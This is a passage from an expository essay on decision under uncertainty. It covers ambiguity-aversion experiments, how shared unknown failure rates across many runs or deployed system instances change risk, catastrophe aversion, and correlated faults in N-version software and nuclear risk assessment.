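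The explanation also doesn't easily account for people who keep the preference after careful thought. Someone who had merely confused one draw with many should give up the preference once the confusion was pointed out. Yet some of Ellsberg's subjects, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking them over, and Savage presumably understood that there would be only one draw. Such people may have a settled dislike of unknown odds. That dislike would conflict with expected utility, and the repeated-trials argument cannot justify it.

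### Urns with known two-stage odds

If people dislike the unknown urn because of the spread of possible winning rates, they should also dislike an urn whose winning rate varies with known probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls each. The first had five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket drawn at random from 0 to 10 set the number of red balls. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black.

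Subjects picked a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. If a random offer from the computer was higher than this price, the subject sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise kept it. Under this procedure an expected-utility maximiser does best to name the true value of the bet, as John does in his game with Patrick. Halevy ran the experiment with 104 subjects and a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, then repeated it with 38 subjects and a prize of $20.

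| Urn | Chances of 0, 1 and 2 wins in two draws | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: five red, five black | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2: unknown mix | depends on beliefs | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3: any number of red balls, equally likely | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4: all red or all black, equally likely | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Each subject's bet covered only one draw, so an expected-utility maximiser would name the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4. A risk-averse person who judged each urn as if it would be used twice would like urn 1 best, then urn 3, then urn 4. The average prices fit neither pattern, since subjects valued urn 4 slightly above urn 3 in both experiments. But with the $2 prize, the differences between urns 2, 3 and 4 could have been due to chance.

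Across the two experiments, 23 of the 142 subjects gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and 22 of these also gave urn 2 that price. Of the other 119, only six gave urns 1 and 2 the same price. Subjects who disliked or liked the unknown mix thus nearly always also treated known two-stage odds differently from simple odds. The repeated-trials argument predicts this connection. A dislike of only unknown probabilities would not produce it, because the odds for urns 3 and 4 are known.

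Halevy then sorted the subjects by their prices for urns 1, 3 and 4, ignoring urn 2. He classed 42 of the 104 subjects in the $2 experiment, and 16 of the 38 in the $20 experiment, as fitting the bundling pattern, in which an urn's value steadily falls, or steadily rises, as the possible mixes spread out. The same number in total, 41 and 17 subjects, fitted a rival theory that Uzi Segal proposed in 1987. Segal's agents weight probabilities unevenly and judge each stage of a gamble separately. They value urns 1 and 4 equally, because all the uncertainty in each is settled in one stage, but may value urn 3 less, because both of its stages are uncertain. Thinking about several draws cannot explain this pattern, since it would make urn 4 the worst of the three for a risk-averse person. Most of the remaining subjects fitted expected utility.

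The prices for urn 2 provided a check on this sorting. If people are bundling, those who price urn 2 below urn 1 should also price urn 4 below urn 3, whereas Segal's theory predicts the opposite. In the bundling group, the correlation between the two price differences was 0.45 with the $2 prize and 0.59 with the $20 prize. In the group that fitted Segal's theory, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.77.

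These results only partly support the repeated-trials argument. Someone who disliked a spread of winning rates for its own sake, and never thought about a second draw, would have the same order of preferences, and Halevy's data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the prices of 36 subjects in the first experiment and 11 in the second did not exactly match any of the theories. Halevy assigned these subjects to groups by assuming that their answers contained some error.

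The size of the price differences is also a problem for this explanation. When the prize was $2, subjects valued the unknown urn at 18 cents less than the known one on average, which equals the expected winnings lost if the chance of winning falls by nine percentage points. If two draws were certain and every mix equally likely, risk aversion could justify a difference of about that size at most. A 1% chance of a second draw could justify far less. The explanation therefore works only if subjects behaved as if repetition were likely or the series long.

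Suspicion does not explain the results well either. Subjects chose their own colours, so nobody could have known in advance which colour to stack an urn against. In the $20 experiment, Halevy also used real beads and pouches so that subjects would not suspect a trick.

### Choosing once and choosing a hundred times

The most direct test would be to have people choose once for a single draw and once for a long series. Liu and Colman (2009) did something close to this in *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, after finding no published experiment that systematically compared single and repeated ambiguous gambles.

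Studies of gambles with known odds had already found that repetition makes a favourable bet more appealing. In a well-known story, Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept 100 such tosses. With a fair coin, his chance of losing money over 100 tosses is well below 1%. If the coin instead had an unknown bias that was the same for every toss, with all biases equally likely, the chance of an overall loss would be about a third.

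Liu and Colman asked students in Taiwan to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls and an urn with an unknown mix. A correct guess of the ball's colour would win an imaginary 500 Taiwan dollars with the known urn and 600 with the unknown urn. In the first experiment, 22 of 69 students (32%) chose the unknown urn for a single draw, and 35 (51%) chose it for 100 draws. In the second experiment, Liu and Colman told students that every mix was equally likely and varied the order of the questions. The share who chose the unknown urn rose from 38% for one draw to 53% for 100.

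Other students imagined running a company and choosing between two service programmes. One had a 50% chance of success, and the other had a chance somewhere between 40% and 80%. When the choice covered ten foreign subsidiaries instead of one market, the share who chose the ambiguous programme rose from 57% to 71% in the first experiment and from 38% to 68% in the second.

Repetition thus made people more willing to accept ambiguity. This does not contradict the repeated-trials argument, which applies when all the draws share one unknown rate. Students who chose the unknown urn for 100 draws read that a computer would reset its mix before each draw, so the rate could change from draw to draw. If every mix is equally likely each time, 100 draws from the unknown urn are equivalent to 100 from the known urn, except that each win pays 20% more. An expected-utility maximiser should therefore choose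 the unknown urn whether there is one draw or 100. The students' answers for 100 draws were closer to this standard than their answers for one.

The programme question is less clear. Liu and Colman told students that success or failure in one country would not affect the chances in another, but some students may still have assumed a single unknown rate for all ten countries. If every rate between 40% and 80% is equally likely, the ambiguous programme succeeds 60% of the time on average. This advantage could easily outweigh the wider spread, even for a risk-averse student.

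The results show that people distinguish between one draw and a long series when someone points out the difference. This does not rule out Schneeweiss's suggestion that they treat a single draw as if it were one of many, because the repeated question also introduced the resetting. A student who had been imagining many draws from one fixed urn would have had good reason to worry less on learning that the mix would change each time. We cannot tell from the experiment whether this explains the results, or whether they are due to the causes that Liu and Colman suggest, such as a fear of losing that fades over many draws or a belief that luck evens out.

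To test the repeated-trials argument, an experimenter would have to keep the same mix for all 100 draws and hold each participant to one colour. Liu and Colman calculate that, if the mix is reset between draws, someone who chooses the unknown urn has a 96% chance of winning more than 25,000 Taiwan dollars, the average total from the known urn. If the mix were fixed, and every mix equally likely, this chance would fall to about 58%, and the chance of fewer than 30 wins would rise from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 30%. A risk-averse participant might then reasonably choose the known urn despite its smaller prize.

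## Deciding whose failures are added up and how losses grow

An operator who applies the repeated-trials argument to a real deployment has to decide whose failures to add up, and then how much harm each further failure adds. Alice did not have to make either choice. Her total was her own winnings, while a system's failures may fall on thousands of different people.

### The user, the operator and the regulator

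Suppose each of the 10,000 runs serves a different user. Each user faces only one run, so they should be indifferent between A and B, even if a failure would be fatal. The operator answers for all 10,000 runs and should prefer A, given the rising loss used earlier.

A regulator who oversees 100 such operators oversees a million runs. If all the operators use B, there is a one in ten chance of about 10,000 failures, and the total has a standard deviation of about 3,000 around a mean of 1,000. If each operator uses a different new system, with its own one in ten chance of being bad, about ten of the systems will probably be bad, and the standard deviation falls to about 300. A regulator who cares about the national total might therefore be content for each operator to take a gamble that the operator should not want to take.

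The user, the operator and the regulator can agree on every probability and still rank A and B differently, because they add up different failures.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, raises a similar question about machines that make decisions for people, such as self-driving cars. It is often unclear whose proxy such a machine is. It could act for a "low-level" agent, such as the car's owner, or a "high-level" agent, such as a manufacturer or regulator who controls the behavior of many cars. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the answer affects how the machine should treat risk.

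In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who must settle 100 independent choices of this kind at once can save 100 people for certain or 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so choosing the certain rescues looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that a machine may need to be risk-averse when it acts for a low-level agent, but should be risk-neutral in each choice when it acts for a high-level one.

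Both answers have drawbacks. If designers follow the attitudes of individual users, they respect reasonable disagreement about risk, but more people will almost certainly die overall. If they follow the high-level view, companies and governments take control of decisions that individuals used to make, and users may face results they would never have chosen.

Thoma assumes that the repeated choices are independent, and a shared unknown rate changes her result. In her example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma puts the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people at about 0.7%.

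Now suppose the 0.1% is an average like B's, so that the chance of a crash is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1% with probability 0.1. Changing lanes will then kill either nobody or about 2,000 people. The average is still 200, but changing lanes now has a one in ten chance of killing far more people than staying in lane would, and more repetition won't reduce that chance. A regulator who counts every death equally should still have the cars change lanes, but one who thinks 2,000 deaths are more than ten times as bad as 300 should have them stay in lane.

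Repetition therefore removes a reason for caution in Thoma's examples but creates one when the runs share an unknown failure rate.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss whose attitude to risk should guide AI systems that act with little supervision. They compare two models, a "proxy agent" that copies its user's attitude and an "off-the-shelf tool" whose attitude is set or tightly limited by its developer. A proxy agent that books restaurants, for example, needs to know whether the user would give up a guaranteed table at a mediocre place for a 50% chance of one at a much better place.

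Clatterbuck and her co-authors also point out that reckless systems can expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. This liability can build up across users. If 10,000 users each accept one run of B, the developer faces a one-in-ten chance of about a hundred failures, a risk no single user faces. A system that copied every user's attitude perfectly would not address this risk, because a user with one run has no reason to think about the total.

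### Zhao's argument from the long run

An argument in Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* might seem to imply that the operator should ignore the spread in B's total. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. Over 100 independent outbreaks, however, the risky response saves 50,000 people on average and the safe one saves 40,000. The chance that the risky response does no better is only about 2.8%.

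Zhao argues that almost everyone would prefer to take the option with the higher expected value throughout a long series like this, even if the choices in it differ from one another. The exceptions are people so risk-averse that their utility falls exponentially or faster as their losses grow.

Zhao then has to connect the series to the single decision. Someone who prefers to maximise expected value over a lifetime, but plays safe in each decision, ends up with a series of choices they like less than the policy they rejected. Zhao thinks such a person should adopt the best long-term plan and stick to it. He argues similarly that each person in a society should follow the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. He concedes that the lifetime argument may not apply to someone near the end of life, who has too few decisions left for the risks to average out.

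Zhao notes that the argument depends on independence. Samuelson's colleague, who refused a bet on one coin toss, would have accepted 100 such bets on separate tosses. But if one toss settled all 100 bets, he would either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that.

A shared unknown rate combines these two cases. B's runs are like separate tosses once its rate is fixed, but which rate it has is like one toss that settles the whole series. For Zhao's argument, then, choosing to run B 10,000 times is a single decision.

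A long run could therefore justify B only if it consists of many deployments. Suppose the operator will choose 100 times between a familiar system with a known failure rate of 0.0015 and a new system like B. Each new system has its own independent unknown rate, and each deployment lasts 10,000 runs. Under the rising loss used earlier, the familiar system is the better choice for a single deployment. Over all 100 deployments, the familiar systems fail about 1,500 times and the new ones about 1,000 times on average, and the new ones have fewer total failures about 94% of the time. By Zhao's argument, the new systems are now the better choice, as long as the harm depends only on the combined total.

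This condition may fail. If a bad system overloads the local hospital whenever it is deployed, that harm recurs and does not average out. Zhao also excludes series in which the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others. For a company with one main product, deploying it may be such a decision.

Maximising expected moral value does not always mean minimising the expected number of failures. If the hundredth failure does more harm than the first because no ambulance is free, the operator should include that extra harm in the average. Someone who accepts Zhao's whole argument can therefore still prefer A to B. His argument counts only against what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, a dislike of spread that goes beyond the harm itself. The operator needs to know how much of the rise in the loss function comes from actual harm.

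### Four loss functions for systems A and B

How loss grows with the number of failures can change which system is better. The table compares a case where each failure adds the same loss with three cases of ruin, a loss so complete that further failures add nothing to it. The last column gives the known failure rate that would be exactly as bad as B.

| Loss over 10,000 runs | System A | System B | Better choice | B's equivalent known rate |
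|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every failure | 10 expected failures | 10 expected failures | Neither | 0.001 |
| Ruin above 50 failures | Chance of ruin near 0 | Chance of ruin 0.10 | A | 0.0042 |
| Ruin above 5 failures | Chance of ruin 0.93 | Chance of ruin 0.10 | B | 0.0003 |
| Ruin at the first failure | Chance of escape 0.00005 | Chance of escape 0.90 | B | 0.00001 |

If every failure adds the same loss, the operator is indifferent between A and B, as before. If ruin comes only above 50 failures, A is almost perfectly safe, since it fails about ten times, while B's one in ten chance of being bad becomes a one in ten chance of ruin. The operator should then prefer even a system known to fail four times as often as A to B.

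With a limit of five failures, the preference reverses. A predictably leads to ruin, while B has a 90% chance of never failing, so the operator has a good chance of surviving with B. If a single failure means ruin, B is as good as a system known to fail about once in 95,000 runs. Even then, the operator might run neither system, since B has a one in ten chance of causing ruin.

These reversals do not conflict with the earlier proof that a spread of rates lowers expected utility. The proof assumed that each further failure does at least as much harm as the one before, but failures after ruin do no further harm. When the first failure means ruin, utility curves the opposite way, and a wider spread of rates with the same average raises expected utility for any series of two or more runs.

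When the limit is higher, the better choice depends on where the limit lies relative to the likely totals. If the operator can survive 13 failures but not 14, the chance of ruin is about 0.14 with A and 0.10 with B. If the operator can survive 14, A's chance of ruin falls to about 0.08, and A becomes the better choice. With a limit far above 100, neither system is likely to cause ruin, so the choice hardly matters.

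### Why later failures might do more harm

Limited capital is one reason each further failure can cost a company more than the last. The company can pay for a few failures out of its reserves. To pay for more, it may have to borrow at high rates, sell equipment cheaply or give up profitable work. Once the company is bankrupt, its owners' losses usually stop growing, but the losses of people it can no longer compensate continue to grow.

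Suppose the company can compensate five victims and goes bankrupt if there are more. Owners who care only about avoiding bankruptcy should choose B, which has a 0.10 chance of causing it, compared with 0.93 for A. But A leaves an average of five victims uncompensated, and B leaves 9.5. A regulator who wants to keep this number low should choose A, because each victim beyond the fifth adds to the harm.

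Emergency services provide another reason. If a town's ambulances can handle 20 accidents, the 21st victim has to wait. If each failure causes one accident and all the accidents happen at about the same time, A leaves an average of 0.003 victims waiting and B leaves eight. But 100 accidents spread over a year would not strain a service that can handle 20 a day, so the operator should add up failures over the period in which they make one another worse. That period may be a day for ambulances and a year or more for a company's reserves.

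Lost trust is harder to model. Users may forgive a few failures and then leave in large numbers, and the benefits of all later runs would be lost with them. Later failures would then do more harm than early ones, until most users have left and there is little trust left to lose. If the public would abandon the system after its first failure, the loss of trust resembles ruin at the first failure, which favours B.

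### Whether many deaths together are worse

Some people think that 100 deaths in one disaster are worse than 100 separate deaths, even ignoring effects such as crowded hospitals. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for a less spread-out distribution of deaths with the same average. If each failure killed one person, B would be more catastrophic than A by this definition, because every agent who is risk-averse over totals does worse with B.

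Both sides have persuasive examples. Rheinberger and Treich describe Cass Sunstein's comparison of 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number is 200 either way, but Sunstein would deal with the larger danger first, because losing two thirds of the US population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. They also describe Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, one will die and the other three will be bereaved. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that nobody dies and almost no chance that anyone is left to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together.

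Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe. It seems fairer to give each an independent one-in-two chance of death. But this also spreads out the total, which can now be zero, one or two deaths.

In general, let the two people's chances of death be p₁ and p₂, and hold the sum of these chances fixed. The way the risk is divided affects expected utility only through the term

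p₁p₂ × [U(2) − 2U(1) + U(0)].

The product p₁p₂ is largest when the two chances are equal. So if someone prefers an equal division, the second difference in the brackets must be positive, whereas risk aversion over the number of deaths requires it to be negative. Keeney concluded that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equity must be risk-prone.

Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, rejected this conclusion because he held that such utility functions cannot represent the value of fairness. In an example from Thoma's chapter, one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Tossing a fair coin seems fairer than simply choosing one of them, but exactly one person suffers either way, so a utility function over outcomes alone cannot favour the toss. Someone who values fair procedures for their own sake could favour the toss and still dislike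 a wide spread of deaths.

Keeney's result also assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend it to correlated risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, and work out when a stronger correlation makes a risk more catastrophic. With B, the shared rate correlates users' risks, but every user has the same 0.001 chance of a failure with either system. The operator can therefore choose A to avoid a catastrophe without dividing the risk less equally.

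The number of deaths may not be the right measure of loss. Many proposals set the social cost of an accident with N deaths at N to the power α, where α is greater than 1 if large accidents are disproportionately bad. With α equal to 2, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. But if each of B's failures is a separate accident with one death, each has a social cost of 1, and A and B are equally bad by this measure. They are no longer equal if the operator instead raises the total number of deaths in the deployment to the power α.

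Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that the evidence does not justify any such function of N, partly because an accident can signal future trouble. Two accidents with the same number of deaths can therefore require very different responses. This objection fits A and B well, since only a failure of B gives information about later runs.

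Surveys do not show a general aversion to catastrophe. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, three show catastrophe aversion, thirteen show a preference for the more spread-out risk, and three are mixed. In work by Baruch Fischhoff that they describe, at least 70% of respondents chose an uncertain number of deaths over a certain one in every version of the question. However, Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that most of their respondents were averse to catastrophe.

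People may choose this way because they hope to save everyone, and the wording of the question also matters. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked respondents about a disease that threatened 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one in three chance of saving all 600. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that all these surveys were hypothetical. Such answers are weak evidence of what people value, and they cannot show what an operator ought to value.

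An operator who wants to count each additional failure as worse than the last can therefore justify this better by citing specific consequences, such as the delay once all the ambulances are busy, than by citing a general rule that each death counts for more when there are many.

### When the total is small beside the agent's resources

Even if losses rise, the effect of rate uncertainty may be too small to matter. Let R be the number of failures that would use up all the agent's resources. Suppose that losing a share x of those resources does harm in proportion to x + x², so that the loss of a small share is nearly proportional to its size. Measured in units of one failure's direct cost, the loss from K failures is then

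R × (K/R + K²/R²) = K + K²/R.

The rising loss used earlier, K + 0.01K², applies when 100 failures would use up everything. The variance of B's total is about 900 larger than A's, so B's expected loss is about 900/R higher.

- If R is 100, B's extra expected loss is equivalent to nine failures, nearly as much as the direct cost of the ten expected failures.
- If R is 10,000, it is equivalent to 0.09 of a failure. The operator should prefer A only to this small extent, and would accept a known rate of no more than about 0.00101 to avoid B.
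- If R is a million, it is equivalent to less than a thousandth of a failure.

The effect shrinks because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. An agent who was strongly risk averse over small losses, and kept to the same pattern for larger ones, would behave absurdly. Zhao gives the example of a utility function in which each extra dollar lost makes the result four times as bad. An agent with this function would pay 50 cents to avoid a one in three chance of losing a dollar, which may look only a little cautious. But the same agent would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

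An operator that can easily afford to pay for every failure can still face a sudden jump in losses. If a regulator withdraws the operator's licence after 50 failures, for example, B carries a one in ten chance of losing the licence.

The advantage of large resources also disappears if the deployment grows in proportion. Suppose an operator has 100 times the resources, so that R is 10,000 instead of 100, but also runs B a million times instead of 10,000. The expected number of failures rises from ten to 1,000. The extra expected loss from the unknown rate rises from the equivalent of nine failures to 900, so it is as large relative to the operator's resources as before.

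## Checking whether the instances share one failure rate

System B compares badly with A over 10,000 runs only because all of B's runs have the same unknown failure rate. An operator who assumes a shared rate without checking may turn down a system that is just as good as A. An operator who wrongly assumes that the runs have separate rates may accept a one in ten chance of about a hundred failures while expecting ten. In many deployments the rates are related but not identical, so the operator needs some idea of how closely they are related.

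### Separate, shared and partly shared rates

As before, B is as good as A if each run has its own rate, unrelated to the rates of the other runs. Every run then fails with probability m, independently of the others, so a particular series with k failures has probability

mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is also its probability at a known rate of m. The total number of failures, K, therefore has exactly the same distribution for B as for A, and the two systems are equally good under any loss function.

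For rates that are partly shared, let c be the correlation between the failure rates of two different runs. It is 1 if the two rates are always equal and 0 if they are unrelated. The covariance between the two runs' scores is then cv instead of v, and so

variance of K = nm(1 − m) + n(n − 1)cv.

If some pairs of runs are more closely related than others, c is the average over all pairs.

The operator can roughly estimate c by asking how much a failure in one run would change the chance they assign to a failure in another. Before any failure, each run of B has a 0.001 chance of failing. Once one run has failed, the chance for another is m + cv/m. The table gives this second chance for several values of c, along with the expected loss under the rising loss function used earlier.

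| Correlation between rates, c | Chance that another run fails, after one failure | Standard deviation of K | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0055 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 3.2 | 11.1 |

A correlation of only 0.1 triples the standard deviation of the total, though it raises the expected loss by less than a tenth.

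Two deployments with the same c can carry different risks. Suppose one operator buys ten new systems, each with its own one in ten chance of being bad, and gives each 1,000 runs. Then c is about 0.1. Another operator runs only B, and thinks it 10% likely that all the runs share a failure rate and 90% likely that each run has its own. Here c is also 0.1, and both operators have an expected loss of 12.0. But the operator who runs only B has a 1 in 100 chance of more than 50 failures. The operator with ten systems has about a 1 in 700 chance, because roughly half of the systems would have to be bad. If more than 50 failures would mean ruin, an operator can't judge the risk from c alone.

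### The same software at different sites

Copies of a program contain the same faults but can fail at different rates. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat a program's failure rate as the probability that it receives an input on which it fails. The rate therefore depends on both the program and what its users ask it to do. Instances are likely to have the same faults if they come from the same code base, supplier or, for a machine-learning system, training run. They are likely to meet those faults equally often if they also work in the same environment.

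The operator might hope that a wide variety of users will protect it. Suppose B processes customer records, and its fault, if it has one, affects only names with accented letters. The operator spreads the 10,000 runs over 1,000 sites. If B has the fault, each site is equally likely to handle many such names, with a failure rate of 0.02, or none, with a failure rate of zero. The correlation between the failure rates at two sites is only about 0.47.

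Yet the standard deviation of the total is still about 30. The differences between sites make each site's rate more uncertain, so v rises from 0.000009 to 0.000019. But the formula uses the product cv, which stays at 0.000009 for runs at different sites. Over 1,000 sites the differences in customers largely average out, but the uncertainty about whether B has the fault does not. The operator would have to vary the software to reduce that uncertainty.

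If B were replaced halfway through by a new system with an unrelated failure rate, c would fall to about 0.5. An ordinary update would lower c less, because most of the old code, and perhaps the fault, would remain.

### Programs written independently

Using ten different systems brings c down to 0.1 only if the quality of one is no evidence about the quality of the others. Software engineers made a similar assumption in N-version programming, a method in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson published a large test of this assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

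Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more test cases and checked the answers against a program that had already passed several million tests.

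Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall.

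About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Several students forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

The cosine mistake shows why an operator who cares about total failures should worry about more than simultaneous ones. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times, so a majority vote would usually have caught it. If each program had served a different site, there would have been no vote, and the mistake would have raised the failure rate at all four.

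Eckhardt and Lee explain that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². For an input picked at random, the chance is the average of θ². As with two runs of B, this exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ, which here measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur.

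Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they made up a plausible case. On about 99% of inputs, no programmer's program fails, and on each of the rest, at most one in ten programmers' programs fails. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If there were instead some inputs on which more than half of programmers' programs would fail, adding programs could make the vote less reliable.

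For the operator with ten systems, similar mistakes mean that c is higher than 0.1. If the failure rates of different suppliers' systems had a correlation of 0.3, the average over all pairs of runs would be about 0.37, and the standard deviation of the total would be 18.5 instead of 10. Buying from ten suppliers would still help, but much less than the operator hoped.

It is hard to know how far Knight and Leveson's numbers carry over to other software. The programs in their experiment were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the people who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications, and that using several versions could still improve reliability. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*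 complains that accounts of it were inaccurate. More testing cannot always settle the matter. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

The question has come up again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, its tendencies are a further reason to expect the same mistakes, so the operator should test for common faults before counting the versions as separate systems.

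### Many components, one set of data

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts, and they often use one set of data to estimate a shared rate for every pump of a certain type. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for all the pumps. Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to it in 1981.

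Suppose an accident happens only if two pumps both fail, and the engineers are as unsure about the pumps' shared failure rate as the operator is about B's. The chance that both pumps fail is then one in 100,000, as for two runs of B. An engineer who simulates the plant with a separate rate for each pump will get one in a million. Here the mistake makes the estimated average risk ten times too low and also understates its spread.

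*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to avoid this in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The engineer should group components by the data their rates come from, and use a single sampled rate for each group in each round of the simulation. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has published companion guidance on when the correlation between rates is important. Drouin and colleagues note that finding out whether it is important can be as much work as including it.

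They also warn that an engineer who ignores the correlation may underestimate the probability of a combination of failures, such as the double pump failure, and discard it before the simulation begins. Engineers usually discard the least likely combinations because a large plant model contains so many.

Grouping by data is a sensible starting point for an operator too. If the estimate for every instance comes from a single round of tests, an error in that estimate affects the whole total. But the rule can mislead in both directions. Pumps of one type may differ in ways the pooled data don't show, and the students' programs shared faults even though each had its own set of acceptance tests. So the operator should also ask whether the instances have the same design or the same authors.

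### When one event causes many failures

Failures can cluster even when the failure rate is known exactly. Drouin and colleagues distinguish the state-of-knowledge correlation from common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. Engineers have to include both, because neither accounts for the other. One instance of a system can also directly cause others to fail, for example by corrupting a file they use.

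Suppose the operator knows that a system fails at a rate of 0.001, but all its failures come from server outages, each of which ruins ten runs. In 10,000 runs, there will be an average of one outage and ten failures. The standard deviation of the number of failures is also ten, the same as for B with a c of 0.1.

The difference appears in a longer series. Over a million runs, outages cause 1,000 failures on average with a standard deviation of about 100, so the share of runs that fail settles near its average. With unknown rates and a c of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 950, almost as large as the average.

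The two problems also have different remedies. Putting each run on its own server would break up the clusters of ten, but it would do nothing about B's unknown failure rate, because any fault in B would be present on every server. An operator who sees failures occur together should check whether they have a common cause before revising an estimate of the system's failure rate.

### A doctor with many patients

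*A Lot of Ambiguity* (Safra and Segal 2020), a Boston College working paper, describes a situation in which repetition makes people less averse to ambiguity. A patient can have a standard treatment with known odds of success or a new one whose odds are uncertain but, on the best estimate, slightly better. The patient dislikes ambiguity and chooses the standard treatment.

The patient's doctor has the same information and preferences, but she will treat many such patients. Safra and Segal prove that, under certain conditions, she will prefer to give them all the new treatment if there are enough patients. Their explanation is that people may expect to be unlucky when the odds are unknown, but not every time.

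Unlike the doctor, the operator of B starts with no aversion for a single run and becomes more averse as the number of runs grows. One reason for the difference is that the doctor's patients do not share an unknown rate. She believes she will learn nothing from one case about the next, because success depends on characteristics of each patient that she cannot observe. The formal model represents each patient as a separate urn, and the result from one urn gives no information about any other.

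The other reason is that Safra and Segal's patient does not maximise expected utility. A patient who maximised expected utility would take the new treatment, since it is better at the average odds. A doctor who maximised expected utility would choose it too, because with unrelated patients her total has the same distribution as it would at known average odds. Repetition can reduce the aversion of Safra and Segal's doctor only because she already dislikes ambiguity in a single case.

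Now suppose the doctor is unsure about the drug itself. The standard treatment fails 11% of patients. The new drug is equally likely to fail none of them or 20% of them, whoever they are. With 1,000 patients, the standard treatment will fail about 110, while the new drug will fail either nobody or about 200, for an average of 100. A doctor who is risk-averse over the total could reasonably choose the standard treatment, and having more patients would not reassure her. She could, however, learn from the results of using the new drug, because the first failure would prove that its failure rate is 20%.

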